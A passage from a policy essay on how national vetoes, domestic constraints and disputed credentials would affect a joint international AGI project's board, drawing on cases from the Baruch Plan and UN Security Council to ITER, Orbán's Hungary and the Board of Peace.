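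The gain may also go to the legislature rather than the president. If he wanted a ten-month test, he will be disappointed by the 15-month test that the legislature won. This may be why leaders seldom tie their own hands deliberately. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, includes few leaders who did so, and they rarely benefited. That supports Moravcsik's view that executives usually prefer more freedom at home to more leverage abroad.

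A dictator whom nobody at home can overrule finds it hard to use Schelling's argument, because the other side knows he could say yes. His advantage is that he can deliver what he promises. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government breaks an agreement because it cannot get approval at home. Woodrow Wilson helped design the League of Nations, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1919 and 1920, and the United States never joined. Other members of an AGI board might sensibly concede less to a president who could lose the vote at home than to a ruler who could not.

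Some autocrats can create constraints of their own. Jessica Chen Weiss's *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) compares two crises with the United States. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing allowed large anti-American protests. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, Beijing prevented them. Protests are dangerous to the regime and hard to stop once they grow, so allowing them makes it harder for the leadership to back down, while preventing them signals that it wants to settle. This works only if the public knows about the dispute, so it would be little use in a dispute over a secret safety test.

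### The evidence from Europe

European governments have supplied the best tests, because they bargain often and under known rules. Simon Hug and Thomas König's *In View of Ratification* (2002) examined the 1996–97 conference that produced the Treaty of Amsterdam. Governments dropped proposals that might have failed at home, and those with tighter constraints on ratification did better at removing provisions they disliked. This supports Schelling's argument mainly for governments that want to block a provision, and does not show that a difficult parliament helps a government obtain a new one.

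Jonathan Slapin's *Bargaining Power at Europe's Intergovernmental Conferences* (2008) examined governments' positions at the same conference and found that the right to veto the treaty, which needed unanimity, gave them more bargaining power than size or economic weight did. If an AGI board's decisions also required unanimity, a small autocracy might bargain well even without a parliament whose opposition it could cite.

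Schelling's argument has less support in ordinary EU legislation. Stefanie Bailer and Gerald Schneider's *Nash versus Schelling?* (2006) found little sign that domestic constraints helped governments get their way on these laws. Many of the laws needed only a qualified majority, so the other ministers could outvote one whose parliament would not let him compromise. A parliament that resists compromise probably helps a country most when the others need that country's consent.

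A referendum gave Denmark leverage in June 1992, when 50.7% of its voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which could not take effect unless all twelve members ratified it. By December the other members had agreed to exempt Denmark from the single currency and from parts of the common policies on defence and justice, and Danish voters approved the treaty in a second referendum in 1993. Greece had no such leverage in July 2015. After 61% of voters rejected its creditors' terms, the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, accepted terms at least as harsh about a week later, because Greece would have run out of money without them. The creditors also had parliaments to satisfy. Germany's finance minister could truthfully say that a loan needed the Bundestag's approval, and Germany could manage without a deal much more easily than Greece could.

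All of these tests compare democracies with one another, so they cannot measure how a democracy and an autocracy would differ on the same board. They suggest that a legislature strengthens a country's refusal when decisions must be unanimous, but adds little when the other members can proceed without that country. An autocrat with a veto can refuse just as firmly, but other members may suspect him of bluffing.

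### Who keeps promises

Brett Ashley Leeds's *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999) gives the standard argument that democracies are more reliable. Many people can punish democratic leaders for breaking a commitment, so other states can trust these leaders' promises. The same accountability makes it hard for them to adjust when circumstances change. Autocrats can adjust easily, but their commitments are less credible. Leeds tested the argument on cooperation between pairs of states from 1953 to 1978. Pairs of democracies cooperated most, followed by pairs of autocracies and then mixed pairs, which is discouraging for a board that would include both.

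In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argue that democracies may fail to keep their commitments because they regularly replace their governments. Shifting majorities can want different things even if no voter changes his mind. Voters who bear the burden of a war may also refuse to fight for a foreign partner, even if an earlier government promised to. They found that democracies were less likely than other states to help their allies in conflicts.

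Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a broken promise. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky counted how often states fought alongside an ally that had gone to war, and concluded that they honoured only 27% of their alliances. Twenty years later, Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell checked what each treaty required, since a treaty may promise only neutrality, or help against one named enemy. By that standard, states honoured their alliances about three-quarters of the time between 1816 and 1944. Leeds used the same method in 2003 and found that democracies were less likely than other states to violate an alliance in wartime. This may be partly because they promise less. Daina Chiba, Jesse Johnson and Leeds found in 2015 that democracies tend to sign alliances with looser obligations, often only to consult.

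For an AGI board, keeping the terms of a treaty matters more than general helpfulness, so Leeds's measure is the better guide. But Gartzke and Gleditsch are right that elections give democracies many chances to change policy. Suppose a democracy changes leaders every four years, with a 10% chance each time that the new leader reverses its position on some question, while an autocracy changes leaders every 16 years, with a 40% chance. Over 16 years, each would reverse its position 0.4 times on average, even though the autocracy is four times as likely to do so at each change of leader. Leeds and Mattes conclude only that democracies are at least as stable as autocracies even when the interests behind their leaders change, not that they are always more stable.

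### Leaving the organisation

States can also escape their obligations by leaving. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas's *Hello, Goodbye* (2019) found that this was rare, with about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. Countries were more likely to leave when they disagreed with the other members or when important members had already left. Nationalist governments were not the main cause.

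The United States has since gone much further. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered withdrawals from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and both took effect a year later. In July 2025 his government announced it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 2026. On 7 January 2026 he ordered the government to leave another 66 organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. They included the UN's framework convention on climate change, which the United States had joined with the Senate's consent in 1992.

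In the interview *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) argued that democracies are more stable than people think, even after the changes from Obama to Trump to Biden. The recent withdrawals are some evidence against that view. They do not refute her research with Leeds, which ends in 2018 and covers alliances, votes, sanctions and trade but not membership of organisations. But the US record at UNESCO seems to fit Gartzke and Gleditsch's opposing argument closely. The United States left in 1984, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is now leaving again.

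The Paris agreement shows how a legislature can help its government win concessions but make that government's promises less reliable. In 2015 the Obama administration could not have got a binding climate treaty through the Senate. The other governments therefore accepted national targets that were not legally binding, and at the last minute they changed a "shall" to a "should" so that the President could join without the Senate's approval. This fits Schelling's argument that constraints at home can strengthen a negotiator's position. But because Obama joined on his own authority, Trump could also withdraw without the Senate, Biden could rejoin, and Trump could withdraw again.

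A President may be able to withdraw the United States from the project alone, even if the Senate consented to joining. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make treaties but has no rule for ending them, and Presidents have long ended them without it. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding who was right. The checks that make American policy hard to change may therefore not apply when the country leaves an organisation, even if they applied when it joined. The President alone could then withdraw the member with 52% of the votes on MacAskill's board.

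Autocracies also leave international bodies. In 2025 Nicaragua's ruling couple, Daniel Ortega and Rosario Murillo, withdrew the country from several UN bodies, and the juntas of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS. Other autocracies stay and ignore decisions they dislike. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China declared the ruling void but remained a party to the convention. Counts of withdrawals leave out such cases, so they probably make governments that value a seat more than the rules attached to it look more cooperative than they are.

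In December 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids the President to leave NATO unless two-thirds of the Senate approves or Congress passes a new act allowing it. Congress could pass a similar law before the United States joined an AGI board, though the NATO law has never been tested in court. Even if courts upheld such a law, it would only keep the United States on the board, and the President could still refuse to cooperate.

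## How have rulers used vetoes in shared international bodies?

Rulers have used vetoes in the UN, the European Union and other shared bodies to stop decisions they disliked, demand something in return for their consent, and protect allies from the other members. Five cases from 1946 to 2026 help show who decided such votes, what they blocked, how the other members responded, and how far each body resembles a joint AGI project. All five are famous or unusually well documented. They can show how a personal veto works, but not how often one causes trouble, because rulers who never object leave little to study.

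### Atomic control in 1946

In June 1946 President Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented an American plan for atomic energy to a UN commission of twelve states. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. No government has since proposed a closer parallel to a joint AGI project with a monopoly.

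Baruch also wanted penalties for violators that no country could veto. The American report on which he based the plan had deliberately avoided both subjects, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to OSTI, a US government archive.

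Stalin set the Soviet line while on holiday in Sochi, and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was in New York. Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198*, proposed that the Soviet Union call for permanent international control and inspection under the Security Council, and asked Stalin to approve this or give other instructions. Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030*, agreed, but told him to separate atomic control from control of other arms reductions and make only atomic control permanent. He also approved Molotov's proposal about the veto, writing that instructions on using it were for internal use and that speeches should stress that the Soviet Union had never misused it. By then the Soviet Union had cast about nine vetoes in less than a year.

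A week later the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, suggested that the Security Council's five permanent members agree on a common approach to the veto. In a telegram to Stalin, Molotov (1946) accepted the idea of consulting before votes but saw no reason for a new agreement. In *Incoming Cable No. 2209*, sent on 3 December, Stalin (1946) went through an American draft on disarmament point by point. He told Molotov which wording to fight for and where he could give way, and advised against one addition because the other side would see through it.

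Stalin therefore controlled the Soviet vote personally, but mostly by approving Molotov's drafts. Other delegations could only guess at this. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) thought that Molotov's deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, "appeared to be acting under instructions to make no concessions", although Stalin had allowed some flexibility five days earlier.

At the end of December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. It did not have to use that veto until June 1948, when it blocked a resolution approving the commission's work.

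A Soviet committee would probably have voted the same way on the Baruch Plan. The plan would have stopped the Soviet bomb programme, which Stalin had accelerated in August 1945, while letting the Americans keep their bombs until the last stage. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Americans were also inflexible. Time magazine reported at the time that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with Baruch's refusal to compromise, and that he accepted a Canadian compromise only when he had almost no support left. Baruch's demand to remove the veto made agreement harder, but a softer demand might also have failed.

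The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) draw lessons from the episode for other dangerous technologies. One is that radical plans for international control can win broad support, though some of that support may be cynical. Stalin's support for inspection looks cynical, since he was building a bomb as fast as he could when he approved it.

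A dictator can thus obstruct an AGI project before it has a board, by refusing to join and building his own system. Baruch's argument about penalties also applies to the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, where a member that cheated could be punished only if it voted for the punishment.

### The Security Council

The Soviet Union gave up the use of its veto for about seven months in 1950. Its delegate, Yakov Malik, walked out of the Security Council in January because the Nationalist government still held China's seat after losing the civil war. When North Korea invaded the South in June, the Council passed one resolution condemning the attack and a second recommending military help for the South, with no Soviet delegate present to veto them. Moscow called the second resolution illegal in the *Statement by the Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs of the USSR* (Soviet News,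 1950).

Gromyko wrote in his memoirs that he advised Stalin to send Malik back to use the veto, and that Stalin refused. Other Soviet leaders knew what was happening. The Soviet translation of a telegram from UN Secretary-General Lie (1950), which contained the first resolution, went to Stalin and six colleagues. There is no sign that they voted.

That August, Stalin explained the boycott to Klement Gottwald, the Czechoslovak communist leader, who had doubts about it. In *Letter from Filipov to Soviet Ambassador in Prague*, Stalin (1950) gave four reasons: to show solidarity with communist China, to expose American policy towards China as foolish, to make the Council's decisions illegitimate, and to give the United States a free hand to commit "more foolishness". He claimed to have achieved all four, since the Americans were now stuck in Korea and distracted from Europe.

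Stalin had an obvious motive to present a blunder as a plan in his letter to Gottwald. Kim, in *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, thinks the letter reveals much about Stalin's goals in the war, while another historian in the same exchange doubts that events went largely as Stalin had expected or wanted. The letter is better evidence of who decided whether the Soviet Union took part in the Council, because Stalin wrote that it might leave and return again, depending on circumstances, and mentioned nobody whose agreement this would need.

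Malik returned in August, when it was his turn to preside, and could block further resolutions. The United States then took the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November 1950 the Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which lets it recommend action, including the use of force, when a veto blocks the Council.

More recent vetoes have mostly protected allies. The counts below cover draft resolutions from 2011 through 2025 and exclude votes on amendments.

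| | Drafts vetoed | Most common subject |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 33 | Syria (18) |
| China | 14, all with Russia | Syria (10) |
| United States | 11 | Israel and the Palestinians (10) |
| Britain and France | 0 | None |

Russia's vetoes on Syria shielded Bashar al-Assad's government from sanctions, a referral to the International Criminal Court and an inquiry into chemical attacks. Russia also used the threat of a veto to bargain over aid. The UN Security Council had let UN convoys enter Syria through four border crossings without Assad's permission, but it had to renew that authorization regularly. Western governments accepted a cut to two crossings in January 2020 and to one that July, because a Russian veto would have closed them all.

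The United States used its veto to protect Israel in much the same way under Obama, Trump and Biden, often as the only member voting against. But in December 2016 Obama ordered an abstention that let the Security Council condemn Israeli settlements, and he did not need Congress's consent. Britain and France have the same veto and last used it in 1989. Whether a country has an ally to protect therefore seems to explain its use of the veto at least as well as whether it is a dictatorship.

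The other members can do little in response to a veto. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine. Within a week the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but Russia ignored the condemnation. That April the Assembly agreed to hold a debate after every veto, which may embarrass the state that cast the veto but cannot overrule it.

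Vetoes might matter more on an AGI board, because the board would control whether a model is deployed, and members could not deploy one by passing a recommendation in another forum. A member might also use its veto to protect an ally. Under MacAskill's plan, if an ally trained a forbidden model, the United States could use its block on major decisions to protect that ally's good standing.

### ITER after the invasion of Ukraine

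ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a rare case of dictatorships and democracies jointly developing a technology. Its members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and the European Union. The EU pays about half the cost and each of the others about 9%, according to Science|Business, a news service on research policy.

The founding treaty, published as Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), gives every member one veto over a long list of subjects. The members' council must be unanimous to:

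- choose the Director-General or change the staff rules;
- set the total budget or the members' shares of it;
- admit a member;
- recommend an amendment to the treaty, which every member must then ratify.

The members try to reach consensus on other matters, including the annual budget. If they can't, they vote, with votes weighted by contribution. Any member except the host, the EU, may withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction costs.

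ITER has no rule that lets its members expel one of their number. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, suspended Russia's observer status within weeks and later decided to let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire. Ukrainian scientists called for ITER to ban Russia too, but a European Commission official, Jan Panek, told the European Parliament that the treaty did not allow it, according to Science|Business. Science|Business also reported that the ITER council met that June without discussing Ukraine. Members could have proposed an expulsion clause, but Russia would have had to ratify it.

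Russia also made parts that the other ITER partners needed, including superconducting material for the magnets and eight of the devices that heat the plasma, a third of the total. FAIR, a particle accelerator in Germany that also has a Russian shareholder, found no legal grounds for excluding Russia either, but its managers cancelled the Russian contracts and ordered replacements, mainly in Europe. Russia's legal position was much the same in both projects, but ITER's partners had more to lose by cutting it off.

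Russia is not publicly known to have used its veto at ITER since the invasion. In September 2022 the council appointed a new Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, a decision that needed votes from both Russia and the governments arming Ukraine. In June 2026 the council shortened the notice that staff receive before losing their jobs. All the members approved the change, according to a protest letter by a staff union, Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026). The same month Barabaschi signed a research agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Russian nuclear laboratory (ITER, 2026).

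Cooperation has had some disruptions. Transport sanctions delayed Russian parts, even though the EU exempted the project itself from its sanctions. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, American delegates had trouble travelling to a council meeting planned for Russia. According to Physics World, all seven members agreed to move it, though the Russians were disappointed.

Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, manages Russia's part in ITER. Putin could presumably overrule it, but has had little reason to. Russia gets access to research that it could not easily afford alone, and a veto would put that at risk. ITER has also not yet produced a fusion reaction, and its members share the results widely. If a joint AGI project produced a model that could bring its members a great deal of money or military power, they would have far more to fight over. ITER is some evidence that a dictator's veto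 can be harmless for years while a project is being built, but we can infer little from it about what would happen once the product worked.

### Hungary in the European Union

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, used his country's veto to obtain money and concessions. The EU needs unanimity among its member governments to impose sanctions, admit a country or change its long-term budget. The Hungarian parliament could legally have replaced Orbán, but only with votes from his own party, which held two-thirds of the seats for most of his time in office. V-Dem came to classify Hungary as an electoral autocracy, although Orbán could still lose an election and eventually did.

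In late 2022 Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. The other EU governments were deciding whether to withhold €7.5 billion from Hungary over concerns about corruption. In December Orbán's government dropped both objections, and the others cut the amount they withheld to €6.3 billion and approved a Hungarian recovery plan worth €5.8 billion.

A year later Orbán threatened to stop the EU from opening membership talks with Ukraine. The day before the leaders met in December 2023, the European Commission released €10.2 billion in frozen funds to Hungary. During the meeting, Orbán left the room so the other 26 leaders could approve the talks. The Commission said Hungary had earned the money by reforming its courts. The European Parliament considered the reforms insufficient and sued the Commission.

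Orbán blocked €50 billion in aid to Ukraine the same night, but he gained very little from that veto. The other leaders prepared to raise the money without Hungary, and some spoke of suspending its voting rights. On 1 February 2024 he consented in return for an annual debate on the aid and a possible review after two years. The concessions he won seem to have depended on how badly the others needed his vote, as the win-set model of bargaining predicts.

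In June 2022 he also used the veto to have Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church and a supporter of the war, removed from a list of people facing sanctions. He later used it to stop Ukraine's membership talks from moving to their next stage.

The other EU governments increasingly worked around Orbán. Until December 2025 they had to renew the freeze on Russia's central bank assets unanimously every six months. They then froze the assets indefinitely, using an emergency power that requires only a qualified majority. They also agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. But one part of the loan still needed unanimity, and in February 2026 Orbán blocked it, demanding that Russian oil start flowing again through a damaged pipeline in Ukraine.

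On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán and won more than two-thirds of the seats. The EU approved the loan later that month, after the oil had started flowing again. The election and the repair came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered more to the approval. Magyar wants better relations with the EU and the release of Hungary's remaining frozen funds, but he opposes fast-tracking Ukraine's membership and may use Hungary's veto to block it.

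An AGI board that needed unanimity would be open to the same tactics. A ruler could withhold consent to a safety rule until the others offered his country chips, money or early access to a model. The EU already controlled billions of euros that Hungary wanted, and its lawyers could sometimes find a legal basis for acting without unanimity. A new board with a short treaty might have neither advantage.

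### Trump's chairmanship of the Board of Peace

In November 2025 the Security Council approved a Board of Peace to oversee the rebuilding of Gaza. Russia and China could have vetoed it but abstained. Moitra (2026) notes in *The Charter of the Board of Peace* that the Council had authorised only a transitional body for Gaza, while the board's own charter suggests a much wider role. The charter sent with the invitations, which the Times of Israel obtained and published (Magid 2026, *Full text*), does not mention Gaza.

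Each member state has one vote, and most decisions need a majority. This looks like formal equality, but every decision also needs the chairman's approval, and the charter names Donald Trump as the first chairman. He alone can:

- invite states to join and renew their three-year terms;
- remove a member, unless two-thirds of the members object;
- choose and dismiss the executive board that sets the agenda, and veto its decisions at any time;
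- decide what the charter means when members disagree;
- reject any amendment to the charter;
- dissolve the board whenever he considers it appropriate.

The board dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it. A state that pays more than $1 billion in the first year is exempt from the three-year limit on membership, but the chairman can still remove it.

None of these powers depends on Trump being President of the United States. The charter makes him chairman and "separately" the first American representative. He stops being chairman only if he resigns or the executive board, whose members he picks, unanimously finds him incapacitated, and in either case a successor he has chosen takes over. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that a US official confirmed he could keep the post. The next US president could choose a new American representative from January 2029, but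 that representative would have one vote, subject to Trump's approval. Read literally, the charter would also let Trump remove the United States.

Trump holds his veto on the Board of Peace personally, whereas Stalin held his as leader of the Soviet Union. If the politburo had replaced Stalin, the next leader would have controlled the Soviet vote. No voter, legislature or party in any country can take the chairmanship from Trump. JURIST's *Trump's Board of Peace* (2026) compares him to a "sole proprietor". Congress could refuse to fund the board, and a new President could withdraw the United States with immediate effect. Either action would make the board much weaker, but Trump would remain its chairman.

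Trump is not publicly known to have formally vetoed a decision of the members, and he may never need to, since he controls who joins and what they discuss. He used his control of membership almost at once, withdrawing Canada's invitation on 22 January 2026, days after its prime minister, Mark Carney, gave a speech in Davos about great powers coercing smaller ones. France, Norway and several other European democracies declined to join, while Egypt, Turkey, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan accepted. This suggests that rulers with few checks at home may find such a chairman easier to accept, though many of them also had interests in Gaza.

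The Board of Peace builds nothing and depends on voluntary contributions, so it resembles an AGI project mainly in its legal form. But it shows that states will sign a charter giving one named person a veto over all of them. The leader of a country that dominated an AGI project could ask for the same terms, and would not need to be a dictator at home to get them.

### Do autocracies veto more often?

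No widely used dataset compares how often democracies and autocracies use vetoes across international bodies. Daniel Blake and Autumn Lockwood Payton collected the voting rules of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, which show who had a veto but not who used it. They found that how democratic the founders were made no significant difference to the rules they chose.

The UN's list of vetoes goes back to 1946, but only five states can appear on it, so the best comparison is within one country over time. Russia vetoed two draft resolutions in the 1990s under Boris Yeltsin, when it was more democratic, and 33 between 2011 and 2025 under Putin and his ally Dmitry Medvedev. The timing makes this weaker evidence that autocrats obstruct more, because Russia vetoed only four drafts from 2000 to 2010, when Putin was already dismantling its democracy. The sharp increase came after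 NATO used a Security Council resolution to help overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011, which Putin condemned, and as civil war threatened Assad in Syria. The United States, a democracy, vetoed far more drafts in the 1980s than the Soviet Union did.

The EU allows a better comparison because all its members have the same veto on the same subjects. Michal Ovádek of University College London has collected publicly reported vetoes there since 2011, and Hungary accounts for about two-fifths of them. Hungary was also the only member that V-Dem classed as an autocracy for much of that time, so the data cannot separate the effect of its regime from that of Orbán himself or of the money the EU was withholding.

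Any such count also misses vetoes that were never cast, because diplomats usually drop or weaken a proposal once they know a member will block it. Baruch's plan had been failing for a year and a half before the Soviet Union vetoed anything connected with it.

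## Does a seat belong to the state or to whoever rules it?

Stalin could refuse international control of atomic energy, and Orbán could block aid to Ukraine, because the other members accepted that each man's government spoke for his country. The seats legally belonged to the Soviet Union and Hungary, which is why Magyar inherited Hungary's veto when he took office. On an AGI board, each state would presumably own its seat too, and whoever controlled its government would normally fill it.

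A state keeps its treaties, debts and memberships when its government changes, even in a coup. William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, applied this rule in 1923 as arbitrator between Britain and Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fled two years later. The next government cancelled his dealings with two British companies, one of them a bank, and argued that Britain had never recognised him. Taft ruled that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica because it had actually run the country, however he had come to power. International lawyers call this test effective control. The companies still lost on other grounds. The bank, for example, had good reason to know that Tinoco wanted its money for himself.

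### Who fills a disputed seat at the United Nations

Every year, each UN member sends the General Assembly a list of its delegates, signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. A Credentials Committee of nine countries, which by custom includes the United States, China and Russia, examines these lists before the Assembly decides whether to accept them. For most dictatorships this is a formality, but sometimes two rival governments send delegates for the same country.

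A United Nations committee report lists four tests that Cuba proposed in 1950 for deciding which government represents a state: effective authority over the territory, the general consent of the population, willingness to meet the obligations of the UN Charter, and respect for human rights. Soviet-bloc delegates argued for effective authority. The UN General Assembly's final text, *Recognition by the United Nations of the Representation of a Member State* (1950), included none of the four. Members were instead to consider the Charter's purposes and "the circumstances of each case", which left them free to decide almost any way they liked.

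The debate arose over China's seat. Malik had walked out that January because Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government still held it. That government kept the seat for 22 years after fleeing to Taiwan in 1949 because American-led majorities protected it. Chiang had a veto on the Security Council while ruling less than 2% of the people he claimed to represent, and in 1955 his government used it to keep Mongolia out of the UN. China remained the same member when the Assembly voted in October 1971, by 76 to 35 with 17 abstentions, to seat Beijing's delegates and expel Chiang's.

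In Myanmar, the army overthrew Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government in February 2021. Her UN ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, denounced the coup in the General Assembly, and the army dismissed him the next day. He ignored the dismissal, and the Credentials Committee has put off choosing between him and the army's nominee every year since, so he remains in place. He kept the seat again on 2 December, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar's seat at the United Nations* (2026). Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup, became civilian president in April, but his government still does not hold the seat. His foreign ministry calls the ambassador's position "merely a temporary arrangement", according to Arab News' *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision*.

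China and Russia are friendly to Min Aung Hlaing and sit on the committee, yet they did not object to putting off the decision. A democracy campaigner told DVB's Burmese service that this was because, if they forced a vote of all 193 members, Min Aung Hlaing's government would lose badly and the opposition would gain recognition.

The Taliban control far more of Afghanistan than the army does of Myanmar, but they have done no better at the UN. The last government's diplomats still hold the seat, and only Russia recognises the Taliban, according to VOA's *Afghanistan marks 80 years at U.N. as Taliban are denied country's seat*. The committee also deferred its decision when the Taliban last ruled, from 1996 to 2001. But the diplomats have little power. Rahmati (2026), in *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*, notes that no Afghan delegate has addressed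 the Assembly's annual debate for six years. Dostyar, in *How the United Nations Can Turn Afghanistan's Seat Into a Path Forward*, describes the diplomats as holding the seat without voting rights, presumably because Afghanistan has unpaid dues, for which the Charter suspends a member's vote. Andisha (2026), in *A System Working*, defends keeping the Taliban out. He has a stake in this as the former government's envoy in Geneva, but he admits that other states could withdraw their support at any time.

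Effective control of a country explains who fills most seats, but in disputed cases other governments' interests matter at least as much. The UN can leave a dispute open for years because it rarely needs any one country's vote, but an AGI board might not be able to. Suppose the army seized power in a member state that hosted one of the project's data centres. The board would have to choose between the ousted government's delegate, who could still vote on safety rules but could no longer let inspectors into the building, and the army's delegate, who could let them in but would take orders from the generals.

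Neither draft design has a rule for whether a seat belongs to the state or to its ruler. MacAskill's list of major decisions leaves out credentials, so a simple majority would presumably decide them, and the United States would choose who represented the member. On the two-seat council that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States would be the only other government that could judge a dispute over China's seat.

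### Pogge on what recognition is worth

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that the effective-control rule rewards people for seizing power. Any group with enough force to govern a country gains what he calls the international resource privilege and the international borrowing privilege.

The resource privilege lets a ruler sell the country's oil or minerals and make the buyer their legal owner. Pogge contrasts this with a gang that overpowers the guards at a warehouse. The gang can sell the goods, but its customers don't own them, and the true owner can demand them back. A company that buys oil from a junta does own it, and foreign courts will protect its title. The borrowing privilege lets a ruler take out loans that the country must repay after he has gone. If a democratic successor refuses to repay them, the country may be unable to borrow again.

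Pogge argues that these privileges help oppressive rulers pay for soldiers and weapons, leave later governments in debt, and increase the incentive to seize power by force. One of his examples is Nigeria, where the government controlled large oil revenues and the military ruled for about 29 of the 33 years from 1966 to 1999.

Pogge did not apply this to AI. An extension of his argument to a seat on an AGI board would go as follows:

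1. A group seizes a member state's government, and the other members accept its delegate.
2. The group can now trade the country's vote for aid or contracts. Under the draft treaty published by Forethought, it would also collect the country's profits from the project and could buy the most advanced chips, as other members can. These powers resemble the resource privilege.
3. Its votes continue to bind the country after it falls, as a loan would. Some, such as a vote to release a model's weights, would be irreversible.
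4. The money, and perhaps the AI itself, help the group to stay in power.
5. Other ambitious officers can see all this in advance, so the government becomes more worth seizing.

The first step, seating the junta's delegate, is the easiest to block. A junta that cannot sell its oil to one country can look for another buyer, but only the board can give it a seat. If members reliably refused delegates sent by governments that took power in a coup, a coup would not win its plotters a seat. The UN's record suggests that members would refuse some of these delegates and accept others.

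The argument also matters mainly in countries where a coup is likely. Most of MacAskill's nine founding members look safe, though South Korea's generals seized power in 1979–80, and its president declared martial law in December 2024, which parliament made him lift within hours. The danger would be greater among members that joined later.

### Does a richer prize attract more coups?

The best evidence comes from oil, and it is mixed. Pogge relied on a study by Ricky Lam and Leonard Wantchekon, who found that democracies were less likely to survive when natural resources made up more of the economy. That doesn't show that resources lead to coups, because a democracy can collapse without one. In a 2019 study, Frode Martin Nordvik looked at coups directly, using changes in the world oil price. Higher prices promoted coups in countries that produced oil mostly on land and prevented them in countries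 that produced it mostly offshore. He thought this was probably because governments build up their armies to guard oil on land, which also gives more soldiers the means to seize power.

In 2015 Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found that rising oil wealth made dictatorships less likely to fall to rival autocratic groups and increased military spending, which may deter plotters. A valuable office may tempt more people to seize it, but it may also give its holder more money to stop them.

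The closest evidence on seats concerns the UN Security Council. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith reported in 2010 that countries elected to the council became less democratic, restricted the press more and had slower economic growth than comparable countries. The effects were stronger in countries that were not already democracies. This fits Pogge's claim that outside rewards help bad rulers keep power, but the study did not measure coups, and no study appears to have tested whether a seat in an international body encourages them.

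### Two membership principles in existing AI bodies

If seats can strengthen bad rulers, a charter might admit only countries with acceptable governments. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a 2026 paper by Guey, Bougault and colleagues, compares 15 AI bodies and agreements. Four already select members by their values. One is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, whose founders committed themselves in 2020 to human rights and shared democratic values. Another four are open to every state: two UN initiatives, a 2023 Chinese declaration and WAICO itself, which China proposed in 2025. The rest are regional or admit members in other ways.

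Guey and colleagues also scored what each body emphasises. They added up to one point each for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted up to one point each for rights and safety. The four bodies with a values test average −1.25, and the four open to all average about +1.1. WAICO scores +2. The scoring method creates part of the gap, because openness raises the score and bodies open to every state tend to stress it. The researchers also did not check whether other people would code the documents the same way. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their draft dates from June, when WAICO was still a proposal.

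In July, 29 countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement. They included China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Guey and colleagues had predicted that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership. None of these six appears to, but the prediction could still be wrong if many of the other 23 signatories do.

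Open membership does not settle which government represents a state when two claim to. If Myanmar applied to WAICO, the members would still have to choose between Min Aung Hlaing's government and its opponents. Neither open membership nor a democracy requirement determines how members vote once they join. MacAskill's plan combines the two, with only democracies as founders but open membership afterward.

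### The case for equal seats

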